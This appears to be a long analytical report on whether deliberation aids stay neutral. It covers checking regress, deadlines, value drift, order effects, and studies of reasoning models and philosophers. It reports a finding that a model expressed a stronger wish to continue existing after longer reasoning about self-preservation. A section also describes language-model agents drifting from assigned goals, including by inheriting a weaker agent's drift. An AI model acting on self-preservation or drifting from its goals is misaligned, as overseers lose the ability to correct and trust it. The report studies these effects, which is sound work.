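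A person who wavers endlessly between two rules can still have a settled answer in cases where the rules agree. Under both rules about promises, one should keep a promise when doing so also does the most good. An aid can therefore be neutral on such a case.

### Checks on checks

Careful people may also deliberate without end because they keep checking their work. Someone who reaches a conclusion about what they value may worry that it is mistaken and spend another week going over it. That week's reasoning may contain mistakes too, so it seems to need its own check. Cole could end such worries by doing a multiplication. But if the right answer is by definition the one ideal deliberation would produce, nothing outside the deliberation can confirm it. Whatever process someone proposes as ideal, such as a century of thought with a panel of critics, it is easy to describe a more careful one.

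This regress prevents the run from halting, but the run can still settle. If every check upholds the conclusion, the answer never changes. The run fails to settle only if the checks keep overturning the answer forever.

Whether they do depends on how quickly the risk of reversal falls. Suppose the checks are independent and that, from the second one onwards, check number k overturns the current answer with probability 1/k². The expected number of reversals is then about 0.64, and the answer eventually settles with probability 1. If the probability is 1/k instead, each check is still less likely than the one before to change anything. But the expected number of reversals is about 13 in the first million checks and 20 in the first billion, and it grows without limit. With probability 1, the reversals never stop. A reasoner can therefore be right to grow ever more confident that the next check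 will change nothing, and still never settle.

### When every aid fails

If unaided deliberation would never settle on an answer, every aid fails the test. Even a calculator left switched off on the desk fails. Its owner deliberates exactly as they would have without it, but there is no settled unaided answer to compare with the aided one. Failing the test is therefore evidence of influence only if the unaided deliberation would have settled.

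One possible repair borrows a convention from the logician Stephen Kleene, who counted two computations as equal if they give the same result or if neither gives a result. The switched-off calculator then passes. But so does an adviser who finds a client wavering endlessly between law and medicine and leaves them wavering endlessly between music and farming. An adviser who helps the client decide fails, even though the client may have hired them to do that.

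Another option is to compare how much time the reasoner spends on each answer. Someone who alternates daily between "yes" and "no" spends half their time on each, so a neutral aid would report an even split. Christiano's oracle scheme gives a similar result for a reasoner who always rejects the oracle's answer. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, this reasoner answers "yes" with probability 1 − q, and the two probabilities are equal only at q = 1/2. It is odd to call an even split a considered judgement, since the reasoner never believes that the two answers are equally likely.

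Such proportions do not always exist either. If someone favours "yes" for one day, "no" for two, "yes" for four, "no" for eight and so on, the share of time they have spent on "yes" keeps swinging between one third and roughly two thirds.

### Reasoning models that loop or think too long

Researchers can observe some of this in language models. A reasoning model writes a long text of intermediate steps before it answers, and researchers can lengthen or shorten that text to see how the answer changes. They measure its length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most of the tasks have known answers, so the studies mainly report accuracy rather than whether a model settles on an answer.

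Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little reasoning but only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. The simple answer often appeared partway through the models' reasoning, which then returned to the distractions.

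DeepSeek R1's longer responses may be a result of its difficulties rather than their cause, because the researchers compared shorter and longer responses among five to each question instead of extending a single run. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports an earlier hypothesis that short responses start on a correct path, whereas long ones start with an error from which the model struggles to recover. DeepSeek R1 showed no comparable fall when the researchers asked for particular amounts of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 did worse under both methods, which is harder to explain in this way. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, however, Gema and colleagues found no such decline.

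In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) came closer to following a single run. They turned off random variation in two open models and recorded each model's answer every 500 tokens, up to 16,000. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. On 60 competition problems, the better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. That drop is about half a problem, so it is weak evidence of a decline. On 198 science questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a difference of about five questions.

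In one counting problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. It then began to double-check and had changed the answer to 198 by 8,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 cases in which a correct answer became incorrect, and judged that in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes such harmful overthinking from reasoning that is merely verbose. In this report's terms, a verbose model has settled but not yet halted. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often keep reasoning because they do not detect that they have reached a correct answer. Some, when given a correct answer, even discard it and start reasoning again.

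Other models get stuck repeating themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. With randomness turned off, a small open model looped in 76% of its responses to competition problems and a larger one from the same family in 37%. One model, asked to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22, repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. More randomness reduced the looping, but the researchers regard this as a stopgap because it does not correct the underlying errors.

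Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, including long divisions and logical paradoxes. The worst model looped on 62% of them, compared with about 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on. Loops often began when a model could neither find a solution nor stop. Models started repeating ideas before they started repeating words.

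The experiments undermine the assumption that a later answer must be better than an earlier one, or closer to an endpoint. They don't show that long deliberation generally fails to settle. Looping differed between models, which suggests it is largely a defect of particular systems, and the systems in these studies are no longer the strongest.

They also provide a clear case of a helpful aid failing the test. Pipis and colleagues had a larger model continue a small model's text from just before the small model entered a loop. The larger model made substantial progress. If it had gone on to solve the problem, the small model would have had an answer it would never have reached unaided, and the aid would have failed the test even though it had not distorted any conclusion.

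Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more of a wish to continue existing when it reasoned for longer about questions on self-preservation. Such a wish is closer to a value, and no answer key shows whether the shorter or the longer reasoning went wrong. Someone would have to decide how long the model should think before they could say which answer a neutral aid should match.

### Setting a deadline

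One simple way to decide is to fix a deadline D. An aid then counts as neutral if R(Q, D) = R_A(Q), meaning the aided answer is the one the reasoner would have held at time D without help. This test doesn't require deliberation to settle, and waiting until D is enough to confirm or refute the match. The switched-off calculator passes as long as its owner also stops at D.

However, the choice of D can determine the verdict. In the counting problem that Zhou and colleagues describe, an aid that answers 220 is neutral with a deadline of 4,000 tokens but not with one of 8,000. An early deadline can also exclude aids that merely save time. Cole had no factors after one Sunday, so a program that supplied them would fail the test if the deadline were set then. With a very late deadline, changes in the reasoner, such as fatigue or forgetting, can affect the verdict.

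The best deadline also depends on the question. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy was highest at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. They could find these figures because they had the correct answers, but this method won't work for questions about values, whose correct answers nobody can look up.

Mathematics occasionally provides a deadline that is not arbitrary. In 2024 an online collaboration proved one for Turing machines, which are minimal models of a computer. If a machine with five states and two symbols starts on a blank tape and has not stopped after 47,176,870 steps, it never will. Someone watching such a machine therefore needs to wait only a finite time to know whether it will ever stop. For machines with six states, the corresponding number is larger than an exponential tower of fifteen tens. No general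 method can calculate the number for every size of machine, because it would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

Practical decisions often have deadlines of their own. If a job offer expires on Friday, it makes sense to ask what the person would have decided by Friday without the adviser. This is probably the least arbitrary choice of D, and it shows whether the adviser changed the decision. But it no longer tests what the person would *eventually* have concluded. If the adviser brings them by Friday to a view they would otherwise have reached in a year, and then kept, the adviser passes the original test but fails this one.

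Reporting the range of deadlines for which an aid passes is more informative than reporting the result for a single deadline D. If the advice matches what the person would have thought at any time between a week and a year later, the exact choice of D hardly matters. If it matches only on days nine to eleven, the agreement may be a coincidence. Whoever makes the comparison should choose the range to test beforehand, because if a reasoner keeps wavering between two answers, each answer will pass at some deadline.

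## Changes in the reasoner over a long run

A later deadline gives the reasoner more time to find an answer, but also more time to change. A thirty-year-old who spends the next thousand years on one question will have spent 97% of their life on it. Their upbringing, education and early friendships would belong to the other 3%, which they might no longer remember. When the counterfactual test allows "enough time", its result may therefore depend on what someone would conclude after being kept alive by unknown means and probably given a larger memory.

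### Kripke's objection

The philosopher Saul Kripke objected to questions of this type in his discussion of meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition for those numbers but gives 5 if either number is 57 or more. All their past answers fit both functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic wants to know what fact about this person makes 125, and not 5, the right answer to 68 + 57.

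One reply is that the person is disposed to give the sum. But nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so a function that differs from addition only for those numbers would fit the person's dispositions just as well. Anyone who gives this reply therefore has to appeal to what the person would answer with a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke thought nobody could know this, and that "such speculation should be left to science fiction writers and futurologists". For all anyone can tell, a person changed in this way would start answering 5.

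Stipulating that the enlarged person can still carry out their intention to add would make the explanation circular, because the disposition was supposed to explain that intention.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that scientists idealise in this way all the time. They accept laws about perfectly elastic molecules without knowing what a universe without electrical forces would be like. In the same way, Fodor argued, it can be a law that people with unlimited memory could add any two numbers, other things being equal. Martin Kusch defended Kripke by arguing that the ideal gas law differs from Fodor's law. It belongs to an established theory and approximates the behaviour of real gases, and physicists can make it more accurate by adding the forces it leaves out.

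Kowalenko (2008) sides with Fodor in *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*. Some idealisations are meant to isolate one component of a complicated system, and they can succeed even if they predict the system's overall behaviour badly. Kowalenko argues that psychologists have good evidence that working memory and the understanding of arithmetic are separate components. In one study, older participants solved sums faster than younger ones but no more accurately. If the two components are separate, a person who adds should still be adding when given extra memory.

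A question remains about whose ability the enlarged person would be showing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an ordinary person with a brain the size of the universe would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess. That does not show that the person now has the potential to become world champion.

Kripke's objection barely weakens the counterfactual test in arithmetic, where we can assume that Cole meant multiplication by "×". We know which rule the extended Cole has to keep following, and Kowalenko's evidence suggests that more memory would not disturb it. Memory is much harder to separate from judgement when someone is deciding whether to have children. Their memories of their own childhood may be one of their reasons, so if those memories grew or faded over several centuries, they might answer differently without making a mistake.

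### Galaxy Joe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point with an imaginary robot that wants as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers have written this goal in one place, so they could make the robot far more knowledgeable and intelligent and then check that the goal was still there. Human values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and ways of thinking rather than stored in one place, so nobody can hold them fixed while extending everything else.

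Carlsmith then imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. In galaxy Joe's ideal world, complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines and compute something that the present Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but thinks it probably isn't conscious. The present Joe is more attracted to a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a mistake of "truly ridiculous severity".

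By assumption, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same enhancement. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious that Joe can't see, or has in effect become an alien. Carlsmith suggests that galaxy Joe need not literally be the same person as Joe for his judgement to count, because psychological continuity might be enough. But people with dementia are also psychologically continuous with their earlier selves, so continuity alone does not distinguish growth from decay.

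Galaxy Joe comes from enhancing Joe, not from giving him more time. But someone who kept learning for a million years would need somewhere to store what they learned, so a run with no time limit may also require enhancement. If Joe's run ended where galaxy Joe's did, an aid that recommended the light machines today would count as neutral. Its advice would be supported only by the agreement of a successor whom Joe has no particular reason to trust.

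### Dai and Christiano on drift

Galaxy Joe may have learned something or may have drifted. *Drift* is a change, during a long run, in a reasoner's standards, memory or values that does not result from good reasoning. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, and Paul Christiano disagree about how much drift to expect.

Their exchange began when Christiano proposed separating deliberation from competition. AI systems would earn money and, if necessary, fight wars for people, who could take their time working out what they wanted. Christiano recognised a drawback. At present, a community with very bad habits of reasoning tends to lose out to others, but if its AI systems protected it from competition, the only remedy might be to wait for its members to come to their senses.

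Dai suggested that most communities might need this discipline. In Dai's account, people hold beliefs partly to signal something about themselves, so standards of reasoning can change at random, like fashions in clothing. Some groups happened on standards that worked well and gained power. Other groups then adopted those standards because they had been conquered or wanted to avoid falling behind. Without that pressure, it is unclear what would correct later changes. New technology can also unintentionally disrupt good habits of reasoning, and Dai's examples were cable news and social media.

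Dai guessed that the loss from bad deliberation would easily exceed 50% of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to "hard" ones, leaving roughly 80% intact. Christiano thought competition might halve the easy losses but would not prevent most of the hard ones.

Both guesses have little evidence behind them. Dai cited declines already visible, such as people weighing arguments by the speaker's race or sex, and acquaintances whom nobody could persuade that Donald Trump lost the 2020 election. Dai admitted having no direct evidence that such declines are permanent, but knew of no mechanism that would reliably reverse them. Christiano saw little historical evidence of permanent decline, and noted that many scenarios in which standards get much worse depend on violence or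 insecure property. The proposal was meant to remove those causes. Christiano worried more that people would use AI to lock in a poor view before reconsidering it.

They disagree mainly about recovery. History offers some support for Christiano, since societies have often abandoned bad ideas. But nearly all of those societies had rivals, so their recoveries don't show what would happen without competition.

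In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026, July) rejects the suggestion that humanity's main problem is too little time to think. Dai lists eight flaws that people would have to correct, including that they are bad at philosophy, overestimate their competence at it, and are easy to manipulate or may "go off-rails" on their own. Dai's main reason for hope is that people have somehow made progress on these problems over a very long period and may continue to do so, as long as nobody gains the power to derail the process permanently.

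Dai has become more reluctant to give a number. The philosopher William MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of what it could be. Commenting on this estimate, Dai says he is similarly pessimistic but too unsure how to quantify this to give a figure. MacAskill's estimate covers every way of losing value, so it isn't directly comparable with Dai's earlier guess about deliberation.

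Toby Ord, a philosopher who has argued for a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, is more hopeful. In the discussion below *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord points to three thousand years of progress, often in times when very few people had the freedom to think about such questions. Ord believes "we should get there" if humanity removes the traps it could get stuck in and allows enough time, ideally thousands of years. Dai fears that flawed people might lock in a wrong conclusion early, or end the process too soon out of overconfidence. Ord expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

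### Telling drift from learning

The people who judge that the last three thousand years brought moral progress were shaped by those years. Their approval is some evidence of progress, but people whose standards had drifted would probably approve of the result too.

The counterfactual test needs some repair, because a reasoner who has forgotten half the arguments and come to admire cruelty is a poor standard for judging any aid. But it is difficult to repair the test by excluding such drift from the unaided run, because we would first have to say which changes of mind are legitimate, which is what the test was supposed to establish. Kripke found the same circularity in attempts to describe ideal conditions for an adder.

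Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that reading it would convert them too. They now see the book as close to brainwashing, but after reading it they would see it as a revelation. To decide whether their unaided run should include the novel, they must first decide which of these opinions to trust.

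If the later self decides, it would approve any drift that changes the reasoner's standards along with their conclusions. Giving the decision to the earlier self would prevent much learning. One participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* half-seriously proposed limiting future change by the values of 2026, but conceded that if past civilisations had done this, they would probably have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands.

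Carlsmith, drawing on a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman, considers another possible standard, under which persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. A pattern of pixels that could convince people of anything would fail this standard. Most people's attachment to their home town would also fail, since they would have become just as attached to a different one. The novel would pass, because its persuasion depends on its content.

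Another participant in the same discussion imagines someone who has spent a hundred years looking for the prime factors of a 2048-bit number. A stranger gives them a divisor they had overlooked, then hypnotises them into believing that the number is 2 × 2. They welcome both as new information, but anyone can tell which was helpful by dividing the number by the new divisor and multiplying 2 by 2. Someone points out in reply that a number has the same prime factors however people look for them, whereas values defined by reflection have no such independent standard.

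Some cases are clear even without a full theory of legitimate change. Almost anyone would count it as drift if a reasoner dropped an objection only because they had forgotten it, and would take it seriously on reading their old notes. The same goes for a conclusion they accept only when exhausted. Excluding such cases makes the unaided run a better standard, but it doesn't settle what to do about the novel or galaxy Joe.

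### A model of the best stopping time

The following model is purely illustrative. It assumes that there is a right answer for the reasoner to find and a definite fact about whether something has corrupted their judgement. The chance that the reasoner has found the answer after t years is 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time needed. Each year brings a small risk p of permanent corruption, so the chance of being uncorrupted after t years is e^(−pt). If these are independent, the chance of success at time t is

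S(t) = (1 − e^(−t/τ)) × e^(−pt).

At first S rises, because the reasoner becomes more likely to have found the answer. Later it falls, because there is little left to gain and the risk of corruption keeps accumulating. At the peak, the rate of change is zero, which requires

e^(−t/τ) × (1/τ + p) = p,

and therefore

t = τ ln(1 + 1/(pτ)).

With τ = 100 years and p = 0.001 a year, the best time is about 240 years.

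| Length of run | Chance of having found the answer | Chance of being uncorrupted | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 39% | 95% | 37% |
| 100 years | 63% | 90% | 57% |
| 240 years | 91% | 79% | 72% |
| 500 years | 99% | 61% | 60% |
| 1,000 years | almost 100% | 37% | 37% |
| 3,000 years | almost 100% | 5% | 5% |

A thousand-year run is therefore no better evidence of the right answer than a fifty-year run, and a three-thousand-year run is much worse. Harder questions need more time, and their chance of success is lower even at its peak. If τ is 1,000 years and p is unchanged, the chance of success peaks at 25% after about 690 years.

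The reasoner in this model never knows that they have found the answer. If they could recognise it, as Cole could, they would stop there and later corruption would not matter. The chance of finding the answer before any corruption is 1/(1 + pτ), or about 91% with the original numbers, and allowing more time can never reduce that chance. Long runs are therefore risky mainly for questions on which deliberation settles on an answer but the reasoner never knows to stop.

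The results also depend on corruption being permanent. If a corrupted reasoner instead has a 1% chance of recovering each year, and then returns to any answer they had found, they are uncorrupted about 91% of the time in the long run (0.01/0.011), and a longer run is always better. If recovery is as rare as corruption, the figure is 50%, and very long runs are again worse than moderate ones. In these terms, Dai and Christiano's disagreement about whether people come to their senses is about the recovery rate, which nobody has measured for people deliberating over centuries.

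### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers can measure one type of drift in AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks through a sequence of actions. They choose the agent's goal, so they can see when it departs from that goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) showed that agents may drift from their goals over long tasks when something in their surroundings pushes them towards a different one.

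Newer agents are more resistant to goal drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports experiments in which agents managed a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, with instructions to maximise its profits. Recent models kept to this goal well even under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift and failed to correct course.

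This matters for long deliberation because a reasoner always starts from a record of earlier work. After three hundred years, nearly everything they rely on would come from their own earlier notes, habits and conclusions. They might be good at resisting outside pressure and still carry forward a mistake they made in the second century of deliberation.

Other experiments suggest that drift need not keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) examines how far models depart from a user's original instructions in conversations with many turns. The departures levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced them. The researchers explain this with a model in which each turn adds some drift while some of the old drift fades.

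For example, if 90% of the existing drift carries over from one turn to the next and each turn adds 0.05 on some scale, the total approaches 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, however long the conversation lasts. If reminders reduce the addition to 0.03, the total approaches 0.3. Such bounded drift resembles the model with recovery more than the one with permanent corruption.

These findings are only loose evidence about people or about reflection on values. Each experiment lasted for a single task or conversation, and the researchers knew throughout what the agent was supposed to want. A person trying to work out what to value has no such reference point. Regular reminders of their original values would reduce drift but might reduce learning just as much.

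### Many short runs by fresh copies

A language model's parameters normally stay the same during a conversation, so its user can undo any drift by starting a new conversation. A similar repair for the counterfactual test would replace one long run with many short ones, each by a fresh copy of the original reasoner. In Christiano's oracle scheme, which works roughly this way, nobody deliberates for more than a few days at a time.

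This works very well in the illustrative model with permanent corruption. Suppose fifty copies each spend ten years on the question. Each copy has a 99% chance of remaining uncorrupted and a 9.4% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, compared with 60% for one person working for five hundred years. However, only about five of the fifty copies will have the answer, so a majority vote would not select it. Someone has to recognise the right answer, which is easy if it is a number's prime factors but hard if it is a view about how to live.

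The calculation also assumes that discovery is as likely in the first decade as in any later one. Suppose the answer requires five insights, each of which builds on the one before and takes twenty years on average, so the average total is still a hundred years. The chance that a copy has all five within ten years is then about 1 in 5,800, and the chance that any of the fifty succeeds is below 1%. One person working for five hundred years would still succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

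The copies could leave notes so that each continues where the last one stopped. But notes can pass on drift along with progress, as happened to the agents that inherited a weaker agent's record. The notes may also become too long. Dai observes that the tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies to them grows exponentially. If every argument gets three replies, the tenth round contains 59,049 of them. At a hundred words each, they would take about ten working weeks to read at 250 words a minute, so a copy with only one week could not read them all.

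Some lessons are hard to put into notes. A participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes a high-school student who is sure they value being a doctor, trains for more than ten years, and realises in the first month of work that they hate it. A fresh copy of the high-school student could read a message saying so, but it would still have the original enthusiasm and would lack the experience that ended it, so it might reasonably attribute the message to a bad month.

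Fresh copies also share the original's systematic errors, such as overconfidence about philosophy, so comparing the copies' answers will not expose these errors. A long run at least gives the reasoner a chance to discover them.

A compromise is to let the reasoner think for a long time but have someone review the changes as they occur. Christiano favours something similar for humanity as a whole, with people changing slowly and examining each step before the next. The outcome depends on who reviews the changes. If a fresh copy of the original reasoner can veto any change it doesn't understand, it will veto galaxy Joe whether he is wise or mad. If a copy from one year earlier reviews each year's changes, the reasoner can eventually go far beyond what the original would have understood, but drift can also go that far if it is slow enough to pass each annual review.

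## The order in which considerations arrive

A reasoner who never drifts may still reach different conclusions in different unaided runs, because the same considerations may come up in a different order. An *order effect* is a difference in the final answer caused only by that order. Simplifying a sum has no order effects, because the steps give the same result in any order, but three everyday opinions are enough to produce one.

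### Three claims that cannot all be true

Suppose a town councillor has to decide whether to support a bypass that would run through an old wood. Taken one at a time, each of these claims seems right to the councillor:

- *p*: The bypass would be worth more to the town than it costs.
- *If p then q*: If the bypass would be worth more than it costs, the council should build it.
- *Not-q*: The council should not build it.

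The first two claims imply q, so at least one of the three is false. Suppose the councillor considers them in turn and keeps each one unless it conflicts with those already held. If it does conflict, the councillor accepts its opposite.

The councillor rejects whichever of the three claims comes last, because it conflicts with the first two. When not-q comes last, the councillor concludes that the council should build the bypass. When p comes last, the councillor concludes that someone has overestimated the bypass's value. That conclusion need not be a mistake, since such estimates depend on debatable figures like the value of an hour of a driver's time. When "if p then q" comes last, the councillor decides that being worth the cost is not a good enough reason to build. Two of the six possible orders lead to each outcome.

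All three outcomes are consistent, and going over the claims again changes none of them, because the rejected claim still conflicts with the other two. R(Q, t) therefore settles in every run, but not always on the same answer, so an adviser who recommends building the bypass matches some unaided runs and not others.

### List's condition

List studies this kind of process in general in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (working paper 2002, journal article 2004). The reasoner starts with an inclination to accept or not accept each of several propositions, then considers them one by one. If the propositions already accepted imply the next one or its negation, the reasoner accepts whatever they imply. Otherwise, the reasoner follows the initial inclination. List calls this rule "priority to the past" and compares it to following legal precedent or honouring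 earlier political commitments.

List proved that one order can lead to a proposition r, and another to not-r, exactly when the reasoner's inclinations conflict over r. This means that the reasoner is inclined to accept one consistent group of propositions that implies r and another that implies not-r. The proof has two parts:

1. If there are two such groups, considering the first group first leads to r, and considering the second group first leads to not-r.
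2. Everything the reasoner accepts in a given order follows from propositions they accepted by inclination. So if one order leads to r and another to not-r, some of the reasoner's inclinations imply r and others imply not-r.

Different orders therefore never lead to contradictory conclusions if everything the reasoner is inclined to accept could be true together. A reasoner can easily violate this condition without noticing. The councillor never accepts both a claim and its exact opposite, and the conflict appears only when all three claims are considered together.

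Order can also matter in a milder way. Suppose someone is inclined to accept p and "if p then q" but has no inclination about q. They accept q if it comes up last but leave it open if it comes up first. For order to make no difference at all in List's model, the reasoner must also be inclined to accept everything that their other inclinations imply.

List's reasoner considers each proposition only once. A second pass would remove the milder effect, because by then the reasoner would have accepted both premises and could draw the conclusion, but it wouldn't help the councillor. More time can therefore make up for overlooked implications, but under this rule it can't make up for a hidden inconsistency. A mathematician working from consistent axioms has only the problem of overlooked implications.

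Groups can violate List's condition even if every member satisfies it. In one of List's examples, three members of a government vote on whether to spend more on education, health care and defence, and on whether to raise taxes. Each spending increase has the support of two members. All three oppose a tax rise but agree that the three increases together would require one. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the tax rise and can then afford only two of the increases. If they vote on taxes last, they have already approved all three increases and must accept the tax rise.

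List proved that no voting rule can always avoid this problem if it treats members equally, decides each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone, and always reaches a decision. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore sometimes choose the outcome without changing anyone's mind. This matters for the counterfactual test when the reasoner is a committee or, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, all of humanity.

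### How saving time can change the order

An aid can change the order in which considerations arrive without anyone intending it to. Suppose the councillor accepts "if p then q" from the start and begins investigating the other two claims at the same time. Walking in the wood and talking to the people who use it takes two weeks and leads to not-q. Estimating the bypass's costs and benefits by hand takes six weeks and leads to p. Without an aid, the councillor reaches not-q first and ends up doubting the estimate. With a program that produces the same estimate in a minute, the councillor reaches p first and ends up supporting the bypass.

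The program is neutral on what the bypass is worth, because the councillor would have reached the same figure unaided. Although it made no mistakes and gave no opinion on whether to build the bypass, it is not neutral on that question.

In general, suppose two pieces of work begin together and take times a and b, with a shorter than b. If an aid makes the slower one k times faster, that one now finishes first whenever

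b/k < a, or equivalently k > b/a.

In the councillor's case, b/a is 3, so a program only four times as fast as the councillor would reverse the order. Calculators and spreadsheets don't speed up the weighing of intuitions, so such uneven speed-ups are probably common.

An aid that sped up both pieces of work equally would keep them in the same order. But some considerations arrive at times the aid doesn't affect. If a public meeting about the wood is a month away, an aid that makes all of the councillor's work ten times faster moves the estimate from after the meeting to before it.

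Search engines and textbooks affect order more directly. A search engine ranks its results, and a reader who starts at the top meets the arguments in that order. Whoever writes an ethics textbook decides whether students read about maximising welfare before or after rights. The students might eventually have come across all the same arguments on their own, but probably in a different order.

Such an aid does not necessarily make the order worse. People reasoning unaided also meet considerations in some order, which may depend on chance, such as which friend called first. The aid's effect is easier to see across many people. Suppose half of all councillors would visit the wood before seeing an estimate, and half would see the estimate first. If they all use the same program, they all see the estimate first, and a group that would have been divided comes to agree. An individual councillor still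 cannot tell from this whether the program changed their own conclusion.

### Order effects in professional philosophers

Professional philosophers should be good at noticing when their opinions conflict. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared them with academics in other fields and with non-academics. Participants judged several pairs of moral scenarios. In the best-known pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. In Push, someone stops it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path.

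When Push came first, 73% of the philosophers gave both acts the same moral rating, compared with 54% when Switch came first. The figures for the other academics were 71% and 55%. Philosophers with a PhD and a specialisation or competence in ethics did no better, at 75% and 50%.

The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. At the end, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first.

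In a larger study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether reflection would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. In Drop, someone uses a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path.

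Half of the participants received instructions to consider arguments on both sides, variants of each scenario and other ways of describing it. They also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), were as follows:

| Scenario | When it came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
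| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating in 45% of cases when Push came first and 24% when Switch came first. The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took, from a median of 49 seconds to 98 seconds on the first scenario, and made them more likely to distinguish between the two scenarios. But they did not detectably reduce the order effect, although the study was large enough that even a fairly small reduction would very probably have shown up. Philosophers who reported expertise on these questions, or stable prior opinions about them, were no less affected than the rest. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed that expertise gives little protection.

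The ratings only partly fit the priority-to-the-past rule. People rated Switch much worse after Push, as expected if they were trying to be consistent with their earlier answer. But people who had first approved of diverting the boxcar mostly still condemned pushing the hiker. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, describe the same pattern in earlier research, where order affected judgements only of acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when people had just judged an unacceptable one. Order seems to change weak intuitions but not strong ones, which suggests that an aid's ordering matters most for questions on which the user's intuitions are weak.

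These results are difficult to apply to the counterfactual test because it compares final answers, whereas participants rated the first scenario before they had seen the second. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that a change between ratings may therefore reflect something people learned along the way. Schwitzgebel thinks experts are unlikely to have learned much from such familiar examples in a few minutes.

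The question about double effect does not have this problem, because everyone answered it after seeing both scenarios, but its original result did not replicate. In 2015, 59% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw the other scenario first. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a useful comparison with the earlier study.

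The experiments show that a minute or two of extra thought does not remove order effects. They provide much less evidence about what would happen over several unaided years, in which a philosopher could return to the two scenarios many times and in both orders. Schwitzgebel does not expect a single presentation to change anyone's opinion for long. The worry is that a philosopher may answer differently from one occasion to the next.

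### Order effects in language models

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can give a model the same considerations in both orders, each time in a new conversation. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 200 dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against it. In one, a user buying supplies for a charity event on a small budget asks whether to choose cheap goods made in sweatshops.

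A simulated user gave both reasons in one message or split them across two, and then asked what to do. The researchers also varied whether the user expressed an opinion and whether further considerations came up. The experiment included 48,000 conversations across four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro). Another copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each recommendation on a nine-point scale from "definitely do not do it" to "definitely do it".

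Reversing the order of the two reasons switched the verdict between for and against in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Presenting the same reasons over two messages instead of one switched the verdict in 10–24% of cases.

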